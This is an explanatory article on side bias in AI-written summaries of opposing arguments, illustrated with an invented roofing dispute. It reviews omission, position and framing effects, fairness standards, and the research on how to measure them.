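# Side bias in AI summaries of opposing arguments

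## What is side bias, and when does an AI condense opposing arguments?

Side bias is a systematic tendency for summaries to favor one of two opposing sides more than the merits of their arguments explain. It matters most when someone has to choose between the sides and reads the summary instead of the full arguments. Language models now write such summaries for judges and arbitrators, among others.

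Before a hearing, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, usually feeds the parties' filings into an AI tool, which returns a timeline of the case and each side's claims (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) described a test of a similar tool on the record of a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The tool, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-old model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote 1,685 summaries of the documents and then drafted an opinion from them. The plaintiffs wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding legal test, and the defendants wanted a lower one. The draft applied strict scrutiny. Rodriguez had already reached the same answer in a published ruling, so the test of the tool harmed no one. But he suspects that the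 tool chose strict scrutiny simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, which has nothing to do with the law. He does not report rerunning the tool with the briefs evened out.

In that case the model is the summarizer, which condenses the opposing arguments, and the judge is the decision-maker, who reads the summary and chooses. The same two roles appear in several other settings.

Courts are the best-documented setting for this kind of summary. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of the 112 had used an AI tool in judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and reviewing documents was the second most common use after legal research. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six judges in Los Angeles and their research attorneys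 have been testing a tool that summarizes motions. In arbitration, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* summarizes both parties' submissions, lets the parties check the summaries and leaves the award to a human. Parliaments publish transcripts that few citizens read, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models as a way to make European Parliament debates accessible. Public consultations collect more statements than any official can read. In a test in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), a summary of such a collection gave too much room to urban planning and education, and too little to infrastructure and transit. In peer review, an editor may ask a model to condense referee reports that disagree about whether to publish a paper. Search engines place a short AI overview above their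 links, and some of the questions people type in are disputed.

The last setting is debate, a proposed method for overseeing advanced AI. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still tell which argument holds up after an equally able opponent has attacked it. A debate may run for many rounds and draw on documents that the judge has no time to read, or that exceed what a weaker model can process at once. The judge may then see a summary instead of the full debate, and the better argument can get lost in it.

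### Four routes to a slanted summary

A summary can come to favor one side through omission, order, framing or misrepresentation. An invented dispute makes it easier to keep them apart.

A café owner paid a roofer $9,000 for a new flat roof. It leaked in the first winter, and she wants $4,000 back for repairs. Her statement is 400 words long and makes three points. The contract promises a watertight roof for five years. An independent surveyor found that the water had entered through badly sealed seams. The surveyor also found that a ventilation duct, which she had installed through the roof after the job, was dry. The roofer's statement is 1,600 words long and makes eight points, none of which answers the surveyor's findings. Two of them blame the duct and a storm that was the worst in ten years. The other six concern such things as his 22 years in the trade, his satisfied customers and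 the owner's late final payment.

The simplest way for a summary to favor one side is to leave out some of what the other side said. A summary might mention the contract, the leak, the duct and the storm but omit the surveyor, the owner's best evidence. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. A single omission could be an accident, but a summarizer that leaves out one side's content more often than the other's across many disputes shows inclusion bias.

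Order is a cause of side bias and leaves no particular mark on the summary. Suppose that the roofer's statement comes first in the input, and the summary includes five of his points and one of hers. When her statement comes first, the same model includes all three of hers and two of his. This is position bias, a tendency to give more weight to text because of where it appears. Detecting it requires a swap test, which means running the task in both orders, because a single summary can't reveal it. A preference for early text consistently favors one side when the order is fixed, as it often is in practice. For example, claimants file before defendants, so a model that gives more weight to early text will favor claimants if the tool always pastes the claim in first.

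Framing means selection and wording that make one reading of the facts more natural than another. A summary could accurately say "The owner complains of damp after an exceptional storm" or "Rain came through seams that the roofer had sealed a few months earlier," but few readers would expect the same verdict after both. Verbs can also frame a dispute, as in "The owner alleges faulty seams, while the roofer explains that the café had cut a duct through the roof." Both people are making claims, but the verbs invite readers to doubt the owner and believe the roofer.

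Misrepresentation attributes to a party something it didn't say, or states its position wrongly. For example, a summary might say "The owner accepts that the duct may have let in some of the water" when her statement reports that the duct was dry. Cunningham and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work by Steen and Markert, separate this from omission because misrepresentation gives readers a false account of what a speaker said, while omission leaves the speaker unheard. The two also need different remedies, since someone can catch a misquotation by looking up the sentence in the source, but a missing argument gives them no sentence to look up.

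### Faithfulness and balance

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. To check this, a person or a program looks in the source for support for each sentence of the summary. Suppose a summary of the roof dispute has six accurate sentences, five about the roofer's arguments and one about the date of the leak. It passes even though it leaves out the surveyor's report, because the check covers only what is in the summary.

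Checking balance works in the other direction, from each side's arguments to the summary. Coverage is the share of a side's arguments that a reader can find in the summary, and the check compares coverage for the two sides. In this example, it is five out of eight for the roofer and zero out of three for the owner. Balance doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A summary could give each party two arguments and still have invented one of the two for each.

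Coverage does not capture everything either, since two summaries can include the same points but frame them differently. Some common automatic scores measure neither coverage nor framing well when there are several speakers, because they reward overlap in wording or meaning between summary and source. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a summary can turn a speaker's opposition into support and still score highly if the rest of the content is accurate. They note that a summary that ignores a speaker can also score highly if someone else in the debate held a similar view.

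Researchers studying balance therefore have to measure it separately from a summary's other qualities. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), raters compared AI summaries that combined positive and negative product reviews. They were told to judge how fairly each summary represented the two groups of reviews and to ignore factuality and coherence.

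AI developers draw a similar line in the rules they write for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists technically true statements, deceptive framing and selective emphasis among the ways to create a false impression. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering the user. But both rules are aimed at something close to intent. Anthropic's forbids trying to create a false impression, and OpenAI's forbids steering in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda. A model could follow both rules and still produce slanted summaries, because side bias requires neither an attempt to mislead nor an agenda. For example, a summarizer with no agenda could drop the surveyor because her report came late in a long input, and the café owner would still lose her $4,000.

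### Three standards of a fair summary

Calling a summary slanted requires a standard for what an unslanted one looks like. The literature contains at least three such standards, and they call for different summaries of the roof dispute.

One standard is equal space, so a 200-word summary of the roof dispute would give the owner and the roofer 100 words each. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) call this standard equal fairness and apply it to summaries of news articles from the political left, center and right. They consider a summary fairer when there is a smaller gap between the best and least represented camps. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic sets a related goal for its models, which is to give opposing political views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis in their answers.

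A great advantage of equal space is that a summarizer can apply it without judging the case, and both parties can check it by counting the words. Where people disagree about values and no evidence would settle the matter, it is hard to see what other rule a summarizer could defend. But equal space makes the weaker side look stronger than it is. The roofer has no reply to the surveyor, yet whatever fills his 100 words will look like one.

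A second standard, which Huang and colleagues call ratio fairness, gives each side the same share of the summary as it has of the sources. The owner wrote a fifth of the text, so she gets 40 words and the roofer gets 160. This is the most literal idea of a summary, a smaller copy of the original, and it makes sense when how much each side said is itself informative. If 1,000 residents write to a council about buses and 900 of them take the same side, a summary that spends half its length on the other 100 misinforms the council.

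How much each litigant writes mostly reflects effort and money. Rodriguez notes that in his own case, the number of briefs supporting a legal test has no bearing on whether it is the right test. Under the proportional standard, a party can get more space in the summary by writing more, and lawyers have a reason to do so once they know that a model will condense their briefs.

The *Model Spec* contains a rule that sounds like ratio fairness but gives different results. On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the assistant to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide attention according to how widely each position is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Ratio fairness instead divides space by how much each side wrote. In the roof example, the *Model Spec* rule would give more room to the owner, whose 400 words are backed by a surveyor.

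The third standard concerns the outcome rather than space, so a fair summary is one that leads its reader to the verdict the full text would support. Hsu and Tan (2021) introduced a version of this standard, called decision faithfulness, in *Decision-Focused Summarization*. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's later rating from its first ten reviews, then picked out sentences from which the model would make nearly the same prediction as from all ten. They also showed people summaries of two restaurants with equal ratings so far and asked which would be rated higher after 50 reviews. Of the four kinds of summary tested, only the decision-focused ones let people beat chance. The idea still holds up, but the comparison with rival methods is dated because the summarizers of 2021 were far weaker than today's.

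This is clearly the best standard for the café owner. It requires the summary to keep the surveyor's report, because a reader who doesn't see the report may well decide the other way. The other two standards don't require this. A proportional summary could still lead to the right verdict, since 40 words are plenty to cover the seams and the dry duct, but the proportional standard doesn't require the summary to include them.

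It also has the most serious drawback, which is that someone must know what verdict the full text supports. For restaurants, later ratings provide that verdict. In a live dispute, the judge still has to find it, so a summarizer that selects content to fit a verdict has in effect decided the case first. If it decided wrongly, it has probably cut the evidence that would expose the mistake. The standard can also be unfair to the losing side. The summary "A surveyor traced the leak to the roofer's seams and found the duct dry" would satisfy it, but the roofer could fairly complain that nobody had heard him. Hsu and Tan guard against part of this by also requiring the selected sentences to reflect the whole range of predictions that the source's individual sentences would suggest.

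The definition of side bias is closest to the third standard, because a difference that the merits explain does not count as bias. A summary that gives the owner 130 words because her evidence decides the matter is not biased, while an even split might be biased toward the roofer. But the choice of standard should also depend on the summary's purpose. There is a strong case for proportion in a consultation. A court owes both parties a hearing whatever the merits, which favors roughly equal space, as long as the summary keeps the decisive evidence. Debate is meant to lead a judge to the correct answer, so the third standard suits it best, and an experimenter can test whether a summary meets that standard whenever the debated question has a known answer.

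## How can side bias in a summary be measured?

Measuring side bias requires the full text of both cases and usually several summaries. A thorough test counts how much of each side's case the summary keeps, repeats the count with the sides in the opposite order, and checks whether the summary supports the same verdict as the full text. Counting by hand is slow, so researchers do much of it with automatic scores and other language models, which have their own faults.

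### Counting each side's arguments

Someone should list each side's separate arguments before looking at the summary. A checker then marks which of those arguments appear in the summary, and the share that appears is that side's coverage, or recall. The checker also compares the points that the summary credits to each side with what that side said. The share of those points that the side really made is the summary's accuracy, or precision, for that side.

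Suppose a summary of the roof dispute attributes four points to the roofer, and he made all four. It attributes two to the owner: that the contract promised a watertight roof, and that her duct may have let in some of the water. She made the first point but denied the second. The roofer's coverage is 4/8 (0.50) and his accuracy is 4/4 (1.00). The owner's coverage is 1/3 (0.33) and her accuracy is 1/2 (0.50). The gap in coverage is a sign of inclusion bias, and the gap in accuracy is a sign of misrepresentation.

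*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) uses the same two ratios for summaries of political articles. The second, called faithfulness there, is stricter than an ordinary faithfulness check because it counts a point that only the opposing side made as an error. An ordinary check against the combined text could accept that point.

The result depends heavily on how finely the checker divides the arguments. A summary that mentions badly sealed seams but omits the independent surveyor who found them keeps only part of the owner's best point, and a yes-or-no mark can't record partial coverage. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) have a model split each argument into single facts and label each one as covered, missing or wrong. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average over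 all arguments. They used this method on summaries that eight small open models wrote of 1,049 Canadian legal opinions. Depending on the model, 28% to 47% of the facts were missing and only 3% to 6% were wrong, so a check for false statements alone would have missed most of the failures.

The checker should count a repeated argument only once. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of reviews in which the positive two-thirds mostly repeat the same two points, while the negative third raises four different ones. If a summary divides its space in proportion to the reviews, it has to repeat the praise. Making each point once is more useful, but under the proportional rule it counts as unfair to the positive reviewers. Li and colleagues took 25 summaries on which their coverage measure and a proportional one disagreed,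 and human raters sided with the coverage measure on 17.

Averaging signed gaps over many summaries also separates carelessness from bias. Suppose a model writes ten summaries, of which five cover side A's arguments better by 0.20 and five cover side B's better by 0.20. The average size of the gap is 0.20, but if gaps favoring A count as positive and gaps favoring B as negative, the average is zero. For a second model that favors A by 0.20 all ten times, both averages are 0.20. Equal Coverage, the measure that Li and colleagues use for single summaries, works like the average size, while Coverage Parity, their measure for a whole collection, works like the signed average. Only Coverage Parity matches the definition of side bias as a systematic tendency. The choice of measure can change how models rank. Of the 13 models they tested, Gemma 2 27B was fairest on Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B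 was fairest on Coverage Parity.

Counting documents instead of arguments takes less work. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) has the summarizer cite its sources after every sentence. It then uses KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the shares of "yes" and "no" documents among the citations with an even split and with the split in the input. A divergence of zero means the distributions are identical. If a summary cites three "yes" documents and one "no" document, its divergence from an even split is 0.13. If the input is 65% "yes", the divergence from the input is 0.02. The same summary is lopsided compared with an even split and almost perfect compared with the input, so anyone who reports such a score has to say which standard it assumes. Citations are also a rough guide to content, because a document cited for a trivial point counts as much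 as one whose whole argument is included. Researchers disagree about how best to trace summary sentences to their sources.

### Swapping the order

The swap test, which runs the summarizer in both orders, yields two numbers:

Position effect = ½ × [(A's coverage when first − A's coverage when second) + (B's coverage when first − B's coverage when second)]

Side effect = A's coverage − B's coverage, each averaged over both orders

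Suppose the summary covers 0.70 of A's arguments and 0.50 of B's when A comes first, and 0.60 of each when B comes first. Each side gains 0.10 from going first, so the position effect is 0.10. A's average is 0.65 and B's is 0.55, so the side effect is also 0.10.

In the first run, the two effects add up to a gap of 0.20 in A's favor. In the second, they cancel out, so the summary looks balanced. A tester who ran only one order would either overstate the preference for A or miss it.

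These numbers are also small enough to be noise. If each side has ten arguments, 0.10 is one argument, which a model may include on one run and drop on the next with nothing else changed. A single dispute therefore proves very little, and a serious test needs many disputes with repeated runs of each. The number of possible source orders also grows quickly, from two for two documents to six for three and 120 for five, so in practice testers with many sources have to use a random sample of orders.

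The swap also requires the two cases to be separate blocks of text, which they aren't in many real exchanges. If B's statement is a reply to A's, putting it first means the model reads the reply before the claim it answers, and any change in the summary may come from that confusion. Testers can safely swap whole opening statements, but not the later rounds of an argument.

A side effect may also come from the merit of the arguments rather than from side bias. A good summary of the roof dispute, for example, would show a side effect in the owner's favor, and removing it would be a mistake. One way to separate merit from bias is to average over many disputes in which each side has the stronger case equally often. If a model still covers defendants' arguments better than plaintiffs', merit is an unlikely explanation. The other way is to account for the strength of each argument.

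### Testing the verdict

One measure of an argument's strength is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one side is right divided by its probability if the other side is right. A ratio of 4 for side A means the evidence is four times as probable if A is right as it is if B is right. When arguments are independent, multiplying their ratios gives their combined strength.

Suppose side A has four arguments, with ratios of 4, 2, 2 and 1.5 in its favor, and side B has four, with ratios of 6, 2, 2 and 1.25 in its favor. The judge initially considers both sides equally likely to be right. A's ratios multiply to 24 and B's to 30, so on the full record the odds are 24 to 30, which means A has a 44% chance of being right and B should narrowly win.

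Suppose a summary has to drop one argument from each side. If it drops the weakest on both sides, A's product is 16 and B's is 24, so A's chance is 40% and B still wins. If it drops A's weakest and B's strongest, B's product is only 5, so A's chance rises to 76% and A wins, even though each side keeps three true points.

Counting arguments doesn't distinguish these two summaries, because both have coverage of 0.75 and accuracy of 1.00 for each side. Weighting the arguments does, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a natural weight because logarithms add where the ratios multiply. With these weights, both summaries keep 87% of A's case, but the first keeps 93% of B's case and the second keeps 47%.

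The example makes several assumptions that don't hold in real disputes. It assumes that the arguments are independent, so none of them rests on the same witness or document as another. It also assumes that there are only two possible answers, that somebody knows the ratios, and that the judge starts from even odds and multiplies correctly. Finally, it assumes that the judge gives an argument the same weight whether it takes up one line or three pages, and treats a missing argument as if nobody had made it. A judge who knows that summaries leave things out might be more cautious.

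The ratios are the hardest to obtain. Even rough ratings of importance are unreliable unless the raters have written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models graded how much details of medical consultations mattered. Without a rubric, two models agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66, though the models and the set of details had also changed.

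An experimenter can also compare verdicts instead of ratios. One group of judges reads the full text, another reads the summary, and the difference in how often they choose side A is the effect of the summary. This method needs many judges, or a model in their place, and doesn't show which omission changed the verdicts. But it comes closest to measuring what matters to the parties, and it detects slanted wording as well as missing arguments.

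### What automatic scores detect and miss

When researchers have thousands of summaries to check, they usually use an automatic score instead of a human checker. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that two texts share. One version, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, so it detects little besides copying. BERTScore can recognize a paraphrase because it converts each word into numbers that reflect its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other text. Neither score depends on who said what. Cunningham and colleagues measured this weakness with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls the idea a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries.

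| Summary of the debate | ROUGE-2, whole summary | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, gives the accurate paraphrase a score near zero and the summary that omits Ringo a fairly high 0.69. BERTScore is less extreme but ranks the four summaries in nearly the same order. The paraphrase scores slightly higher than the reversal and the omission only when Cunningham and colleagues extract the parts of the summary about each speaker and score them separately.

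Entailment checks such as SummaC use a model trained to judge whether one passage supports another. They can catch a reversed claim that word overlap would miss. Normally they test whether the source supports the summary, which measures faithfulness but doesn't penalize omissions. Elaraby and Litman instead test whether the summary supports each argument in the source, which measures coverage. Used this way, different versions of SummaC correlated with the ratings of two legal experts at 0.31 to 0.54. Elaraby and Litman's own fact-by-fact score reached 0.59, a small gain over plain ROUGE-1's 0.54 given the added complexity.

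Ri and colleagues built a more controlled test. Human annotators marked the important passages in political articles, and a model rewrote each passage as a key point. The researchers then assembled 370 summaries from known mixtures of real key points, reversed ones and points from the opposing side, so they knew each summary's true coverage and accuracy. The table shows how well each score tracked these true values and how often it correctly identified the better of two summaries of the same article, compared with 50% for guessing.

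| Score | Correlation with true coverage | Picks better coverage | Correlation with true accuracy | Picks better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 | 78% | 0.33 | 71% |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 82% | 0.37 | 66% |
| SummaC | 0.03 | 49% | −0.02 | 32% |
| AlignScore | 0.26 | 50% | 0.65 | 77% |
| LLM grader | 0.71 | 74% | 0.71 | 54% |

AlignScore is a newer metric similar to SummaC, and the LLM grader is a language model that reads the article and the summary and gives a mark from 1 to 5. No single score is good at everything. The grader has the highest correlations but is little better than chance at picking the more accurate of two summaries of the same article, which a swap test requires. The grader was Mistral 7B, a small model even by 2025 standards, and a stronger one might well do better.

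Whether a study finds bias can depend on which score it uses. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had a model summarize sets of three news articles on abortion in all six orders, then compared every summary with every article. BERTScore showed a significant effect of order, but ROUGE-L and SummaC did not. Ma argues that SummaC, an entailment check, can't detect a subtle shift toward one article because a short overview leaves out details and rarely repeats a source's sentences. Another likely reason is that Ma averaged the SummaC score over all the chunks of an article, so a claim supported by one chunk gets a low score if the other chunks don't mention it. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the highest-scoring chunk.

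All of these scores can hide the loss of one side when they are calculated over the whole summary. A summary of the roof dispute that includes all eight of the roofer's points and none of the owner's three has an overall coverage of 8/11, or 0.73. A summary with four of the roofer's points and two of the owner's gets 6/11, or 0.55. The first summary scores higher even though it leaves out the owner's side, because the roofer made most of the points.

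Human ratings of whole summaries, which researchers use to validate the automatic scores, have a similar weakness. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human raters reject a summary over a single unsupported sentence, as the definition of faithfulness requires. They had five models judge each sentence separately, then compared the human label for the whole summary with the average sentence score and with the lowest one. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average more closely than the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. They also reviewed a sample of summaries that people had passed despite a sentence flagged by all five models, and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were false.

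A human rater may well miss side bias when a summary invents one concession by the owner but is otherwise accurate. A score designed to agree with human raters will tend not to penalize the invented concession either.

### Faults of LLM graders

Language models are the most flexible graders, since they can follow a paraphrase and keep track of who said what. But they have preferences unrelated to a summary's quality. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small models to choose between a human-written summary and an AI-written one. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice as a tie if it changed with the order. The models rarely chose the human summary, and nearly all of them preferred the AI version more strongly when the two texts shared fewer words. When the texts were similar, order mattered more, and smaller models tended to pick the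 first summary while larger ones tended to pick the second.

Fang and colleagues call this overlap bias, but their study doesn't show that the human summaries were better. Some came from a news dataset whose reference summaries are known to contain stray website text, so a grader might have had good reasons to reject them. The results are still a reason not to treat a grader's choice between a model's summary and a human's as evidence of balance.

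Graders can also misjudge their own work. This is usually called *self-preference*, although the error can go in either direction. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes sensible precautions: five models grade every summary in random order, with the summarizers' names hidden, and no grader's marks count for its own summaries.

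The order of the source documents also affects graders that read one summary at a time, because they still have to read the sources. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, now an old model, judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources. They kept the summaries the same and moved the most relevant source documents to the beginning, middle or end of the input. The grader's accuracy against human labels shifted by 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The largest shift, from 52% to 60% (guessing would give 50%), was on a set of news articles that were already in random order, so reordering them couldn't have broken the flow of the text.

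Such a grader can distort a swap test. Suppose it finds more support for whichever case it reads first. If it always reads the two cases in the same order as the summarizer did, its bias inflates the position effect. If it always reads A first, its bias looks like a side bias toward A in the summaries. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. This makes the order of the documents irrelevant, and in their tests average accuracy was only slightly lower, at 63.3% against 64.1% for reading everything at once. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) uses a swap test on graders that choose between two answers. It measures position bias as the difference between the two orders in how often the grader picks the factual answer.

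The most serious fault for measuring side bias is that graders are bad at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models both a poem and an altered copy. Three models scored about 99.5% at finding lines added to the copy, but only 74%, 33% and 30% at finding lines removed from it. This is probably because a model's attention links to words in the text, and a missing line has no words to link to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results a lot, but when grading a summary, the locations of the gaps aren't known in advance.

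Those models are from early 2025, but Fox and colleagues still found the problem in a study published in August 2026. The lead author works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. They made 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a good version and one with a fact removed, added or altered, and asked a model to score both against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight grader setups, the model ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. For facts removed without a trace, which are closest to a dropped argument, the best setup reached 69%. These graders did not reason before answering, but a second family of models that did reason showed the same gap on the two setups that Fox and colleagues repeated.

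Asking the grader to look for missing content, taking several votes and rewording the prompt all helped very little. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one helped much more. This is the same procedure as the argument list at the start of this section. When a grader had to judge a single note with no good version beside it, the best ordinary setup flagged 8% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished between them. With a single prompt telling it to list and check the facts, the grader flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions.

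## Does the side that comes first get more of the summary?

The order of the source texts often changes how much a summary draws on each one, but the first text doesn't always get more of the summary. Some models draw more on the last text, and order hardly affects a few others. Most of the measured shifts are small, and very little of the evidence comes from texts on opposing sides of an argument.

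### An experiment with abortion news

Ma's experiment is the closest to a real dispute. Ma collected 120 articles on abortion from outlets such as The Hill, the Associated Press and The New York Times, and labeled each by hand as supporting abortion rights (pro), opposing them (con) or neutral. Ma then formed 40 sets with one article of each kind, matched for length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, summarized each set in all six possible orders, producing 240 summaries. Ma told the model that the articles took different stances and asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

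The summaries were closest to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore. The table shows how much an article's average score changed with its position in the input, and how much of the variation in scores position explains.

| Article | First minus second place | First minus third place | Second minus third place | Variation explained by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 7% |
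| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 7% |
| Con | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 | 4% |

Articles of every stance gained from coming first, but did about equally well in second and third place. The prompt's request for fairness didn't prevent this, though Ma didn't compare the results with those from a prompt that left the request out.

The study used one topic, one model and one summary per order, so it can't show how common the effect is. The con articles were also milder than an opponent's brief would be, since more than 60% of them came from The Hill and The New York Times. A higher BERTScore for the first article could mean that the summary includes more of its arguments, or only that it borrows the article's vocabulary. Ma thinks that the model mostly adopts the first article's wording and line of argument, which would make the effect closer to framing than to inclusion bias. The score also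 may not reflect whole articles. The model behind BERTScore can read only 512 tokens (roughly 380 words) at a time, and some articles ran to 1,600 words. Ma split the articles into chunks for SummaC, whose model has the same limit, but doesn't describe doing so for BERTScore.

Like SummaC, ROUGE-L showed no significant effect, but its corrected p-value for pro articles was 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Ma's figures also imply that the test treated the 240 scores for each stance as unrelated, although every article appears in six summaries. Differences between articles therefore counted as noise, which makes a small effect of order harder to detect. Comparing each article only with itself in other positions would have made the test more sensitive.

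Huang and colleagues seem to contradict Ma. They had 13 open models summarize coverage of 181 news events, with either a left, center or right article first or the articles in random order. None of their 195 tests found a significant difference from random order, and they conclude that position bias is no longer a severe problem. But their measures can't show which side gained. Suppose a summary gives left, center and right 50%, 10% and 40% of its sentences when the left article comes first, and 40%, 10% and 50% when the right article does. The gap between the best and least represented camps is 40 points both times, so a test on the gap finds no difference, even though the best represented camp has changed from left to right.

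Huang and colleagues also report an oddly narrow range of p-values, from 0.497 to 0.695. If order had no effect, the p-values should be spread between 0 and 1, and about ten of the 195 should fall below 0.05 by chance. The reported range probably describes averages over many tests. Their result suggests that order doesn't make summaries much more or less balanced overall, but it doesn't refute Ma's finding.

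### The start, the end and the middle

Summarization programs relied on the start of a text long before language models took over the task. This works well for news, because journalists put the most important facts first. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, note that copying the first few sentences of an article could outscore many trained models. This reliance on the opening, known as lead bias, would work badly for a dispute, because the reply comes after the claim.

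In 2023, Liu and colleagues described a different pattern, now known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. Language models answered questions well when the relevant passage was at the start or end of a long input, and worse when it was in the middle. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues looked for this effect in summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023). They matched pairs of words in each summary to places in the source, and found that the models drew more heavily on the first fifth of the text than human summarizers did. When they matched whole sentences instead, and counted only text that fit into the model's input, the first and last tenths both supplied more than their share.

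Ravaut and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on matching. They placed one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, labeled it as relevant and told the model to summarize only that one, varying its position in the input. Scores fell when the document was neither first nor last. GPT-3.5's summaries then contained less of the document's information but were just as coherent, so a reader could not have told from the writing that anything was missing.

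A summary that draws mostly on the start of a text isn't biased if the important material is there. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, therefore define position bias as drawing on different parts of a text than human summarizers do. By this standard, GPT-3.5 showed little bias on three of four datasets. The exception was XSum, where articles that can be very long are summarized in one or two sentences. There the models drew mostly on the start, while the human summaries drew on the whole article. A one-line summary of a dispute may likewise draw mostly on the side that comes first.

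All these comparisons with human summaries depend on matching each summary sentence to its source, which is hard when the model has reworded everything. In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue that poor matching produced much of the apparent bias. They use a cross-encoder, a model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how similar their meanings are. For each summary sentence, they rank all the source sentences by score and find the largest drop between consecutive scores. They keep the source sentences above the drop that also beat the average score by half a standard deviation, or the single best match if none does.

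They checked the method against 2,000 summaries for which professional annotators had marked the source sentences. On XSum, 78% of the cross-encoder's matches were correct, compared with 69% for BERTScore and 50% for word pairs. Matching by word pairs also attributed too little of the summary to the start of documents and too much to the end.

With the better matching, the five models in the study drew on later parts of a document than human summarizers did. On a scale from 0 (the start of a document) to 1 (the end), the material used from a set of news articles had an average position of 0.36 to 0.42 for the models and 0.32 for people. On Multi-News, where each input is a collection of related articles, four of the five models drew on all parts of the input in nearly the same proportions as people.

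This is a good answer to Ravaut and colleagues' matching results, at least for news, but not to their experiment with the moving document, which needed no matching. Some of the evidence against the lost-in-the-middle effect is also weak. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the median position on Multi-News was close to 0.5, but a model that took half its content from the start and half from the end could have the same median. The comparison with human summaries is much more convincing because it covers the whole distribution. On scientific papers, models still drew too much on the beginning and the end, even with the better matching. Mistral 7B took 38% of its content from the first of five sections, compared with 27% for people.

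### Position in conversations

Conversations resemble debates more than news articles do. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,773 conversations from six English datasets and one French one. They range from short chats and sales calls to academic seminars and public meetings in US cities, and the French set contains calls to the Paris transport authority. GPT-4o and ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarized the conversations.

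The measure compares the meaning of each sentence in the conversation with the summary, and marks the sentence as skipped if the similarity is unusually low. The summary favors the start of the conversation if most of the skipped sentences come late, and the end if most come early.

In short English conversations, the open models' summaries leaned toward the start in 37% to 47% of cases and toward the end in 23% to 32%, with no lean in the rest. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study, leaned toward the start most often, in 61% of cases, and toward the end in 29%. In long conversations, summaries leaned each way about equally often, and in French most models leaned slightly toward the end.

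Sun and colleagues also report that the bias fell from about 1.4 in short conversations to 0.03 in the longest ones. They warn that this may not mean better balance, since the models may just cover less of a long text. A stronger reason for caution is that the formula takes a weighted average over the skipped sentences and then divides by their number again, so the score shrinks as more sentences are skipped. As a control, Sun and colleagues built artificial summaries from only the first 35% of each conversation. These are as lopsided as a summary can be, yet their score also fell, from 1.55 to 0.09.

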